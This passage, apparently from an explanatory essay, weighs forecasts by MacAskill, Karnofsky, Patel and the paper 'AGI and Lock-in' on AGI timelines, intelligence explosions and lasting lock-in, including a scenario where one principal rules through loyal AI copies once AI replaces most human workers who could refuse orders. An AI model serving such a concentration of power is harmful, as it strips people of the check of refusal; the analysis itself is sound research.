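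The number is MacAskill's personal judgement, not the output of a model. In 2025 he supported it with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also thought there was more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would start within ten years. His overall estimate covers many kinds of lasting change, including space settlement and the design of new minds, so one principal ruling through loyal copies can account for only part of it.

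Karnofsky considers a case in which his three futures are equally likely, but only to illustrate why this century might matter, and he gives no estimate of his own. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a probability of at least 20 per cent that a trillion-year stable society is possible, but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

Patel predicted in 2026 that within 20 years AI would make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, the government and private companies. That would remove most of the people who could refuse a ruler's orders. It would not alone put all the AIs under one principal, and Patel hopes that competing companies will give their models different values.
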